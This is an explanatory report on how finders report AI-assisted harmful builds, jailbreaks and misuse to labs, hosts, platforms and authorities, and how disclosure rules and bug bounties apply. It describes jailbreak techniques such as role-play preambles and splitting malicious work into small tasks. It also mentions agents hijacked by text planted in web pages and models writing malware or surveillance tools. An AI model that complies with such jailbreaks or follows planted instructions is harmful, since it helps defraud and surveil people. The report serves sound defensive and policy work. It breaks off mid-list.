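# Where to Report That an AI Assistant Helped Build Something Harmful

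## What has the finder found, and who can act on it?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write working software on request, and some people use them to build software for fraud, spying or theft. AI labs, the companies that make the models, look for these users and ban them. Anthropic, the lab behind Claude, analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, leaving out bans with too little detail to study. Other cases come to light outside the labs, when someone comes across the finished product, such as a scam site or a kit for breaking into computers. In this report, such a product is called a harmful build, and the person who discovers it is called the finder.

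The finder can tell the lab that made the assistant, the service under attack, the company hosting what was built, the authorities or the public. Choosing among them is hard even for specialists. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* describes uncertainty about what to report, when and to whom as a core hurdle for outside researchers who find faults in AI systems.

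In a hypothetical case, an analyst at a small security firm finds a server that anyone can read without a password. The server contains a program that opens accounts on an online marketplace and uses them to post fake product reviews. A log shows that the program posted some that same morning. Saved sessions from a coding assistant, stored beside the program, show that the assistant wrote most of the code.

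Real finds look much like this example. In January 2026, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) described a malware framework whose developer had left a server directory open, exposing source code, work plans and files in which the coding assistant, TRAE SOLO, had saved parts of its instructions. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security firm SOCRadar found seven exposed servers with ransomware crews' AI chats, stolen credentials and 46 builds of their file-encrypting program. The marketplace half of the example resembles a case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which a criminal group ran bots that signed up on marketplaces and exchanges, paid a commercial service to solve the CAPTCHAs, automated the identity checks and stored the verified accounts for later.

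### A harmful build, a jailbreak or a plain request

Suppose the analyst writes to the lab, "Your assistant builds fake-review bots." That could mean any of three things, and each would require a different response from the lab.

It could mean that a harmful program is already in use, with fake accounts set up and shoppers reading the reviews today. The priority then is to stop the program, which doesn't depend on how the user got the assistant to write it.

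The analyst may have found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Perhaps the sessions show the assistant declining at first, then complying once the user pasted in a long role-play preamble. If the preamble works again in a new session, other people can use it for other purposes. Taking down the review bot won't prevent that, so the lab has to change its safeguards.

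The sessions may also show no trick. The user asked for a script that registers accounts and posts text from a spreadsheet, and the assistant wrote one. Either the lab's rules allow this request, which is a gap in its policy, or they forbid it and the model did not learn to refuse, which is a gap in its training. Honest people who test websites make the same request, so closing the gap may mean refusing some of them.

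In practice, a jailbreak can be hard to distinguish from a plain request. Anthropic found that Claude refused two units tied to Iranian security agencies when they asked outright for profiling and propaganda, but complied with many of their requests for surveillance software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian actor, who had more success after splitting the work into small tasks across separate sessions. One could call this splitting a jailbreak, or say that each small request was a plain one and the safeguards looked at too little of the work as a whole.

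VoidLink is no easier to classify. Its developer began by instructing the model not to write code or give technical details of attack techniques, and included a section on legal compliance. Check Point Research thought this was probably an attempt to get around the safeguards, but left open the possibility that planning first was simply an efficient way to work. The researchers then gave the recovered specifications to a model in the same tool, and it produced code that resembled the original. But they skipped the design stage, where the developer had used the suspect instructions, so the test could not show which explanation was right.

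The analyst in the example could try a narrower test by sending the request once with the preamble and once without it, though the lab's terms may not permit this. If the assistant complies both times, the preamble was probably unnecessary. A single run is weak evidence because a model's answers vary. Longpre and Appel recommend that reports about a model's outputs state how often the unwanted output appears.

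### Flaw, vulnerability, incident, hazard, misuse report

"Flaw" is the broadest of these words. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys existing reporting systems, defines it as a set of conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. The role-play preamble exposes a flaw. The assistant's compliance with the plain request does too, if complying breaks a policy the lab holds or ought to hold. The review program is something a person made with the AI system's help, not a flaw in the system itself.

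The same paper defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations, which includes this morning's fake reviews. It defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and notes only that safety engineers use the first word and security professionals the second. In everyday security work, "vulnerability" has a narrower meaning, a weakness that an attacker can exploit and that its owner can usually fix. The marketplace in the example may have a vulnerability in this narrower sense if its sign-up page lets a bot through.

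Other bodies use different definitions. In OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm, and an AI hazard is an event that could plausibly do so. If the analyst had found the program finished but never run, it would be a hazard under that definition. The OECD also lists the harms that count: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of certain rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A breach of the marketplace's rules is not on the list, so the analyst would have to identify a harm such as cheated buyers, whereas Longpre and colleagues count the policy violation by itself. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses as incidents, and note that there was no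 consensus definition as of July 2025. Because definitions differ, a report that describes what happened and when will be easier for different bodies to interpret than one that relies on the label.

A misuse report describes how someone has used a model to do harm, while a defect report describes a problem with the model or its software. The analyst may need to send the lab both a misuse report, so that it can find the user, and a defect report describing the preamble.

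### What each finder can prove

The analyst has the code, timestamps and fragments of conversation that the operator left behind. These can reveal a lot. Check Point Research could show that VoidLink had passed 88,000 lines of code about a week after work on it began. But the researchers lacked the full chat history, and an outsider normally cannot see whose account sent the prompts.

The assistant named in a saved session may not be the one that answered. Anthropic described resellers who advertised cheap access to Claude and secretly passed their customers' requests to a different model. Even when the name is right, the account holder may be innocent. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on access keys stolen from paying customers, and the traffic appeared under those customers' names.

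Staff of the targeted platform (the marketplace, in the example) have sign-up times, network addresses and clusters of accounts that praise the same seller in the same week. They may never learn that an AI model wrote the program behind the accounts.

A victim might be a buyer who trusted the reviews or an honest seller who lost sales because of them. Receipts, messages and screenshots prove the harm better than anything on the server, but they rarely show how the program was built.

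Nobody outside the lab knows more about the program than the user who built it. That user has the whole conversation and knows who asked for the program and why, but also risks the most by coming forward.

A lab employee can read the prompts and connect one account to others. These records are much better evidence of intent than of results. Anthropic notes that it may see an influence operation while people are still building it, but that its view "ends once it's live". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows the same limit in its account of a romance scam aimed at young men in Indonesia. Judging by their own messages, the scammers had hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

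A second report on the same case can be useful because each finder has different information. Wei and Heim cite research on collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States. Employees of the air traffic service filed 7% of the reports in the federal database and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported. Similarly, a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to open a review of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. The project's reporting also confirmed the identities of the people involved, and Anthropic removed the account.

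### Who can do what

The host, in the table below, is the company whose servers or app-building tool keep the harmful build running.

| Recipient | What it can do about the fake-review program | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| AI lab | Close the user's accounts, change the model's safeguards, share intelligence with other companies and the authorities | Switch off a program that runs on someone else's server |
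| Host | Take the server offline | Stop the operator from moving a copy to another host |
| Targeted platform | Remove the fake accounts and reviews, block new sign-ups, warn its users | See the code, or stop the operator from attacking a different marketplace |
| Authorities | Investigate, compel companies to hand over records, bring charges, issue public warnings | Easily reach an operator in another country |
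| The public | Distrust the reviews, avoid the seller, report further cases | Stop the program |

No row covers the whole problem. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's account staged its malware on disposable servers, so losing one would have done it little harm. Platforms can act quickly and without a lab's help. The operators of a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi counted almost 200 of their accounts removed within days, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that X also appears to have suspended a set of fake accounts independently of OpenAI's findings. But operators plan for such losses. Another group in that publication discussed creating backup accounts and keeping its accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not notice the coordination.

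The authorities and the public can act when the harm depends on people being fooled. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm issued public alerts after scammers used ChatGPT to pose as lawyers recovering money for fraud victims. Such alerts can protect people when closing the scammers' accounts would come too late.

Of everyone in the table, only the lab can close the user's account or change the model's safeguards. Closing the account can interrupt everything the user was building with the model, including projects the finder never saw. The lab can also make it harder for the next person to build something harmful by changing the safeguards.

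### When the model is open-weight

All of that assumes that the model runs on computers the lab controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, and run the model themselves. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the provider of a closed model can still update its filters, monitor use, revoke access or shut the system down after release. The developer of an open-weight model cannot revoke access once people have copies of the parameters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the developer also cannot trace a particular misuse to its source. If the fake-review sessions came from a model on the operator's own machine, the lab has no account to close and no logs to search.

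Better safeguards also help less, because releasing a new version doesn't change the copies people already have. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b alone has over 3 million downloads a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The same paper counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable the safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do this. Running the largest models also takes expertise, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But a review bot is simple software, and its author probably wouldn't need the largest model.

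The Takaichi campaign shows that a lab's refusal to help may achieve little. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign, and it refused. Some weeks later the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without it. OpenAI could not say which model, if any, was used instead, but the user's other reports described wider operations that used locally deployed copies of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.

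Someone can also use a closed model to build a system that then runs on an open one. Anthropic banned a subscriber, probably an independent consultant, who had used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence agency. The platform covered roughly 25 million SIM cards and ran on local models on the agency's premises. The ban disrupted the design work but did not affect the deployed system.

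Some operators rent an open-weight model from a cloud company instead of running it themselves. That company can close the account and search its logs, so the analyst should report to it as well as to the model's developer. The developer may want to know because it can train the next release differently. In the fake-review case, however, the host and the marketplace could stop the program that day, whichever model wrote it.

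## Which rules of software vulnerability disclosure fail for misuse?

Security firms like the analyst's report a software bug privately to the software's owner, give the owner time to fix it, and then publish. This routine is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* defines it as gathering information from finders, coordinating how the people concerned share it, and disclosing the vulnerability and its remedies to them and to the public. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, often coordinates by passing reports between finders and companies. A jailbreak only partly fits this routine, and an analyst who followed it exactly with the fake-review program could leave the program running for weeks.

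### From private report to publication

The analyst could instead have found an ordinary bug, such as the marketplace's sign-up page accepting the same solved CAPTCHA repeatedly, which would let a bot open any number of accounts. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the NSA and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, sets out how a company should handle a report of such a bug.

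The analyst sends the marketplace's security team a summary and a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the bug is real. For example, the analyst could open two test accounts with one CAPTCHA. The marketplace acknowledges the report, ideally within two or three business days, through a separate channel from customer support, where staff might overlook the report or disclose it by accident. Its engineers then reproduce the bug and judge how serious it is. They write a fix, let the analyst check it, and look for other bugs of the same kind.

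The two sides agree on a publication date and keep the bug secret until then, a period called the embargo. On that date the marketplace publishes an advisory that describes the bug and the remedy. If the bug were in a product that customers install, the advisory would also carry a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog, so that everyone could refer to the same bug. A coordinator can help when the company doesn't answer or when several companies share the bug.

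### Why 90 days, and why less from 2027

Without a deadline, a company can leave a bug unfixed for as long as the finder keeps quiet. The 90-day deadline became customary mainly because of Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in Google's and other companies' software. Project Zero (2019) recalled worrying that patches took too long to reach users. The deadline soon caused friction, because the team published flaws in Apple's and Microsoft's software when those companies missed it. In February 2015, the team added a 14-day grace period for companies with a patch already scheduled, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015).

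Between then and July 2019, companies fixed 1,629 of 1,927 reported issues within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. Only 60 went public without a patch. These figures, which come from Project Zero itself, show that companies can meet the deadline, but not how fast they would have fixed the issues without one. In 2021 the team began waiting 30 days after a patch to publish the details, so that users had time to install it.

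AI has weakened the case for both periods. Silvanovich (2026), writing for Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure*, says language models make it more likely that several people, including criminals, will find the same bug. She also considers zero a reasonable estimate of the time attackers need to work backwards from a patch to the bug, which leaves little reason for the 30 days. Her team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it once found a few a year. Project Zero will cut its window to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*.

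Anthropic's disclosure deadline will drop to 30 days a year earlier. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced the change in November. Zorz (2026) reported in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the reason was again the growing chance of someone else finding the same flaw. The terms in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* apply to flaws reported from January 1, 2027. The table compares them with the older rule in Project Zero's *90+30 policy*.

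| | Project Zero's rule since 2021 | Anthropic's rule from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a fix | 90 days | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for the rest |
| Extra time when a fix is close | 14 days | 14 days |
| Deadline when attackers already use the flaw | 7 days | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
| Wait between patch and full technical details | 30 days | Usually 30 days |

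Shorter deadlines don't increase maintainers' capacity to write patches. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some of the others may still have been within their 90-day deadlines. The new policy includes a goal of pacing reports to match what maintainers can handle.

The 30-day period applies only to flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, so someone who reports a problem with Claude can't hold the company to it. Reports about Claude fall under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which directs jailbreaks and security bugs to different addresses.

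All these rules depend on the assumptions that a flaw has one owner, the owner can reproduce it, a fix exists, and secrecy protects people until the fix arrives.

### One owner, or eight

Unlike the CAPTCHA bug, which affects only the marketplace, a jailbreak can affect many companies at once. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described two techniques that got past safeguards with almost the same wording on every service affected. One worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the other worked on seven.

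CERT/CC handled this much as it would a software bug. It notified five companies on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, and published on April 25. The first five had 50 days and X had 17, and CERT/CC gave no reason for the difference. Microsoft's Copilot is listed among the affected services, but there is no notification date for Microsoft.

In the only published reply, DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak "rather than an architectural-level vulnerability". Its status for the first technique is "Not Affected", although CERT/CC lists DeepSeek among the services on which that technique worked. The other six companies have a status of "Unknown" and no statement, yet CERT/CC also wrote that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services. A Claude or Gemini user could not learn from this which services had changed. For an ordinary bug, CISA and its partners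 expect an advisory to name the affected versions and the remedy.

Still, two outsiders got their findings to seven competing companies through one coordinator. Longpre and colleagues point out that recipients of AI flaw reports don't pass them on by default, so most finders have to notify other companies themselves. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for developers to disclose significant risks to one another, and a contributor to Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug-reporting programs, co-wrote a proposal for shared infrastructure that includes a Disclosure Coordination Center. But CISA and its partners warn that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak.

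The fake-review program has one clear owner, the person running it. Telling that person privately and allowing 30 days for a response would give them time to move the server and delete the logs. The lab, the host and the marketplace don't own the program, but each can act against it.

### A defect that someone can reproduce

The CAPTCHA bug works every time, but a jailbreak may not, because a model's answers vary. Pillar Security found that jailbreaks succeed about one time in five on average, according to SC Media. If a lab's staff try a jailbreak with that success rate three times, and the attempts are independent, they will see three refusals about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) and might close a valid report. They would need 14 attempts to bring the chance of missing the jailbreak below 5%.

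To act on a report, developers also need to know which version of the model the finder used, where the finder was, and whether the finder reached it through the website, a programming interface or another company's product. They told Longpre and colleagues that one model reaches users through many products and in several versions and modes. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the other details to an open text box.

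The same arithmetic applies to checking a fix. If the lab cuts the jailbreak's success rate from 20% to 2%, an analyst who tries it ten more times will get only refusals about 82% of the time, and may conclude that it no longer works. But someone who automates a thousand attempts will get about 20 successes.

A model that gives the same answer every time may not have a defect, since honest testers ask for the same sign-up script. The abuse is in how the operator used the script, which can't be determined from the model's answer alone. For jailbreaks, Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate the problem, but a report on the review program needs evidence that connects the program to a user and to real accounts, such as timestamps, account names and the saved sessions. The analyst shouldn't try to reproduce anything, since running the program would post more fake reviews.

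### A fix that ends the problem

The marketplace fixes the CAPTCHA bug by changing some code, and the old trick stops working. A lab can respond to a jailbreak by retraining the model or adding a filter, but either may block the reported wording and still let a variation through.

Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues argue in *Position* (2024) that a developer may be unable to fix a reported weakness in an AI system. Attackers often have dozens or hundreds of methods for altering an input, and each new defense prompts a search for the inputs it misses. Bieringer and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet settled how responsible disclosure should work for AI.

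CERT/CC's earlier *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) concerned one company's model, so nobody had to work out who was responsible for fixing it. But SC Media relayed a BleepingComputer report that the jailbreak still worked around the time the news came out. ChatGPT would remove the prompts but answer them anyway. From outside, this looks like a safeguard that detected the jailbreak but didn't stop it.

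Bieringer and colleagues suggest that organizations collect harmful prompts and share them in batches, which developers can use the next time they strengthen their systems. Batches suit retraining, which also happens in rounds, but they are a poor way to report a jailbreak that criminals are already using, because the report would have to wait for the rest of the batch.

A takedown is the closest thing to a fix for the fake-review program. It can work within hours, but the operator may still have a copy of the code. A finder who follows the usual rule of waiting for a fix before publishing may therefore never be sure that the problem is fixed.

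### Secrecy that protects people

An embargo makes sense when few people know about a bug and a fix is on its way. Once the fix is out, publishing the details gives users a reason to install it. People who use a model on a lab's website have nothing to install, because the lab changes the service for everyone. Publishing the exact wording of a jailbreak therefore does little for them, and if the fix is only partial, it gives everyone else a prompt that still works. This is a reason to withhold the wording for longer than the details of a software bug.

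However, a jailbreak may already be public. Longpre and colleagues note that people post many jailbreaks on social media, and SC Media describes jailbreaks as a common topic on cybercrime forums. CISA and its partners caution that a long embargo doesn't necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw on their own. That applies at least as well to jailbreaks, which people can often look for using only a chat window.

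Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero publicly names the affected product and the date the disclosure deadline expires about a week after reporting a software flaw, but withholds the technical details. Someone who finds a jailbreak could do much the same by naming the model and the kind of safeguard that failed without publishing the prompt.

An embargo doesn't help with the fake-review program, which does harm every day whether or not anyone else knows about it. If the program posts 40 reviews a day, a 90-day embargo allows 3,600 of them and a 30-day embargo allows 1,200. The seven-day rule for flaws already under attack is the closest fit, but it still allows 280. The seven days give the owner time to prepare a patch or a workaround, neither of which is needed for the review program.

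Some secrecy is still useful, because evidence may disappear if the operator hears about the report too soon. But it need only apply to the operator, and only until the lab, the host and the marketplace have saved their records.

### Extend the old channels or build new ones?

CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, argued early on that machine learning vulnerabilities are often fundamentally different from those in ordinary software, for which disclosure practices had evolved over some 40 years.

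*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed extending the disclosure routine to flaws with no security element. The finder and developer would judge a flaw against an extended model card, a document in which the developer describes the model and its intended use. An automated process would verify reports, and an independent panel would rule on them. Such a panel might have been useful when DeepSeek disputed what CERT/CC had sent it.

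Cattell later described the proposal, in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, as the minimum changes needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning. He called it untested and said some of it was being tried at a second Generative Red Team event, an exercise in finding flaws in models. Longpre, Ghosh and colleagues have since drawn on the proposal's definition of a flaw for FLARE-AI, their open-source system for reporting AI flaws.

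CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*, which draws on the organization's own cases, describes new vendors who have no process for outside reports and seem to go through the stages of grief when one arrives. It adds that in conversations with AI developers, it isn't always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean. But the list began as a study of internet-connected devices in 2014 and 2015, when unprepared companies and hard-to-update products were already familiar problems. CERT/CC only later recognized that many of the same problems affect AI.

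That experience supports the security specialists who would rather extend existing channels than replace them. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI security response team at CERT/CC's parent institute, makes this case in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. She argues that someone who spots a problem in one model isn't checking whether other companies' products share it. A coordinator can check, and can issue CVE numbers and public notes to alert everyone who builds on the model. She wants AI researchers to learn from the security field and "change it where it needs to be changed".

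Several companies hold a similar view. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, see potential in adapting cybersecurity's vulnerability management methods. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* favors putting new AI standards inside the CVE Program. Cisco points to a working group that already reviews AI submissions to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of the types of weakness behind vulnerabilities. All three companies sell security products or services, so they have some interest in keeping the present system. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, also urge AI testers to use cybersecurity's decades of experience with testing and reporting.

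Bieringer and colleagues say that adapting existing disclosure processes is "doomed to fail". A typical disclosure requires work from engineers, security staff, lawyers and communications teams, which is reasonable for occasional bugs but not for attacks that can change with every query. Labs also keep their models confidential, so outsiders may be unable to reproduce a problem. Inside a company, the AI team and the security team may each assume that the other is responsible. Yet Sean McGregor and Kevin Paeth, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on FLARE-AI, which feeds reports into CERT/CC's existing system, so the disagreement over adapting existing processes seems smaller in practice than "doomed to fail" suggests.

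Extending software vulnerability disclosure to cover jailbreaks looks like the better option. CERT/CC's April 2025 note reached rival companies through a system built for software. Its main weakness was that it didn't record who had changed what. A coordinator could ask each lab for the jailbreak's success rate before and after the lab's changes, and publish those rates where a software advisory would give a version number.

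Neither side gives much guidance on the fake-review program. Bieringer and colleagues treat the use of AI to attack others as a separate subject, and a CVE number for a program that works as its author intended would help nobody. The analyst would do better to report the role-play preamble and the program separately. The preamble can go to the lab under an embargo, and also to CERT/CC if it works on other companies' models. The report on the program should go out the same day, without waiting for the lab to finish with the preamble.

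## Which reports do AI labs accept and pay for?

The analyst has two reports to send to the lab, one about the role-play preamble and one about the program that is posting fake reviews. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports within a published scope. Those scopes cover defects in the companies' own software and safeguards, not a customer's use of a model to cheat shoppers. The only jailbreaks with an advertised reward amount at either company concern biological threats.

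### OpenAI's three bounties

OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty pays for conventional vulnerabilities in the company's products and systems. OpenAI raised the rewards in November 2026. For a finding rated medium or worse, the middle of the range is now, on average, over four times what it was, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000, or up to $100,000 if it is exceptional. Bonuses for high-quality reports and regular contributors can bring the total to $172,000.

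Most finders have earned far less. Quinn reports in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that the average payment was $590.95 over the three months ending around the end of March 2026.

This program has never covered jailbreaks. Its 2024 rules offered no reward for reporting problems with a model's behavior, and OpenAI asked people to report them through a feedback form. OpenAI (2025) also excludes jailbreaks from its process for assigning CVE numbers, so someone who reports one can't expect the company to list it in the public CVE catalog.

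In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a second program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. Much of it concerns agents, versions of the assistant that browse and carry out tasks for a user. For example, an attacker might plant text in a web page that makes a visiting agent send out the user's private data. The program also accepts reports of an agent taking forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, or doing something else that could plausibly cause material harm. It covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its account controls, such as evading a ban.

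A hijacking attack must work at least half the time to qualify. This spares staff from trying to reproduce an effect they may never see, but it also excludes attacks that criminals could use. If a malicious page hijacks one in five visiting agents, the person who reports it gets nothing, even though the page would hijack about 200 of every 1,000 visitors. Attacks near the threshold are also hard to judge. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% has about a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten independent attempts.

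OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks. The examples it gives are mild, such as a prompt that makes the model use rude language or return information that anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may still reward a flaw outside the listed categories, case by case, if it opens a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Someone who finds a serious jailbreak could argue for a reward on that basis, but couldn't count on getting one.

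The top reward is $7,500, according to Quinn. In the program's first few days, OpenAI paid for two reports, at an average of $500.

OpenAI pays for universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting that work across many harmful requests, through its private Bio Bounty. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and turned a trial covering only GPT-5.5 into an ongoing program for GPT-5.6 and later frontier models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required winners to find a single prompt that made the model answer all five of the company's biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Smaller awards were possible for partial success.

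Applicants give OpenAI their name, affiliation and experience. If accepted, they must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the GPT-5.5 round covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

### Anthropic's bounties and mailboxes

Anthropic's security bounty, hosted by the company HackerOne, covers only vulnerabilities in Anthropic's infrastructure and code. In May 2026, Anthropic closed an older disclosure program and redirected its users to the bounty (Anthropic, 2026). Finders must supply a working proof of concept, and if several people report the same bug, Anthropic pays only for the first reproducible report. It asks finders not to tell anyone else about a vulnerability until it gives written permission.

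Jailbreaks and harmful answers are out of scope here too. The May 2026 bounty rules direct them to a mailbox named modelbugbounty. The separate disclosure policy on Anthropic's website, last updated in February 2025, gives a mailbox named usersafety for "safety issues, 'jailbreaks,' and similar concerns". Someone with a jailbreak can reasonably write to modelbugbounty, since those rules are newer, and copy in usersafety. The usersafety mailbox looks like the better fit for a report that a customer is misusing Claude, because its description covers more than defects in the model.

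Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. The jailbreak has to get past Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard Anthropic built to stop people from extracting dangerous information, and draw out detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions that only participants see. Anyone can apply, but only people Anthropic invites can take part. They get free access to a version of the model for testing.

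The top reward has grown with each round. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in an early round, and Quinn reports a maximum of $25,000 for 2025. Both rounds tested safeguards before their public release, and Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* explains this for the later one. The current program tests the safeguards that customers encounter.

Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may tell people that the program exists and that they belong to it. Without permission, they may not reveal the questions, details of the classifiers, the names of other participants or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. People who don't want to join can use the form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, which also accepts universal jailbreaks on biological threats but mentions no reward.

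The newest program covers cybersecurity. Anthropic launched it on HackerOne when re-releasing Claude Fable 5, a model the US government had forced the company to withdraw in June 2026. Security researchers can submit possible jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. When Anthropic announced the program, it promised to review submissions but didn't mention a reward.

Google and Microsoft have also expanded their bounties to include AI, according to Quinn. When Google opened a dedicated AI program in October 2025, it directed complaints about what a model had said to the feedback tool inside each product, much as OpenAI had done with its form.

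| Channel | What it accepts | Top reward | Who can use it | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Vulnerabilities in products and systems | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Public | Silence until a fix, then an agreed date |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, proprietary leaks, ways around account controls | $7,500 | Public | No terms in the launch notice |
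| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology | $50,000 | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic security bounty | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Cash, with $100 for reports that only change the documentation | Public | Silence until Anthropic agrees in writing |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology | $35,000 | Applicants whom Anthropic invites | Non-disclosure agreement, which also covers fixed jailbreaks |
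| Anthropic's Fable 5 program | Jailbreaks for cyberattacks | None announced at launch | Security researchers | No terms in the launch notice |
| Anthropic's safety mailboxes | Jailbreaks, safety issues and similar concerns | None offered | Anyone | None stated |

### The fake-review case under each scope

If the assistant in the analyst's case was ChatGPT, the Security Bug Bounty wouldn't cover the report, because the review program doesn't exploit a vulnerability in OpenAI's systems. The Safety Bug Bounty covers ways around controls on OpenAI accounts, and Quinn mentions bugs that enable mass account creation, but the review program opens its accounts on the marketplace.

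Slightly different facts could bring the case into scope, even if shoppers saw the same fake reviews. If ChatGPT's agent had opened the marketplace accounts, the analyst could report that as a harmful action by an OpenAI agent. If the operator had found a way to get back into ChatGPT after a ban, OpenAI might pay for a report of it.

The preamble is a jailbreak, so OpenAI could pay for a report of it only under the case-by-case clause. The analyst can easily show harm if OpenAI counts deceived shoppers as harmed users. Showing that the problem has a discrete remedy is harder, because no single change to the model is sure to stop the preamble and its variations.

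If the assistant was Claude, Anthropic's security bounty is ruled out for the same reason as OpenAI's, and its biological program doesn't cover fake reviews. The Fable 5 program doesn't seem to cover a bot that gets past a website's defenses, even though that sounds like a cybersecurity matter. Anthropic lists "captcha solving, web scraping, anti-bot evasion, and purchase automation" as outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers, the systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Fraud and scams are on the same list, unless they involve malware or have some other cyber element. For example, a fake shop that takes money for goods it never sends would be outside the scope, unless it also ran code that infected its visitors' devices.

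A lab can ban someone for work that its cyber classifiers would let through. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of the listed topics and that it doesn't consider others harmful, but it doesn't say which are which. It did treat the criminal group whose bots signed up on marketplaces as a case of misuse.

Both of the analyst's reports about Claude would therefore go to mailboxes that offer no payment and may come with fewer promises. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days and to do its best to keep the finder informed. It gives no such timetable for the mailboxes, although a bot that is posting reviews today is more urgent than many software bugs.

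### How Anthropic would score a jailbreak

A lab that accepts jailbreak reports has to decide which to handle first. Software companies can use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of bugs from 0 to 10, but jailbreaks have no agreed equivalent. Anthropic took the withdrawal of Fable 5 as evidence that the industry needs one. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft is called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale.

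Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
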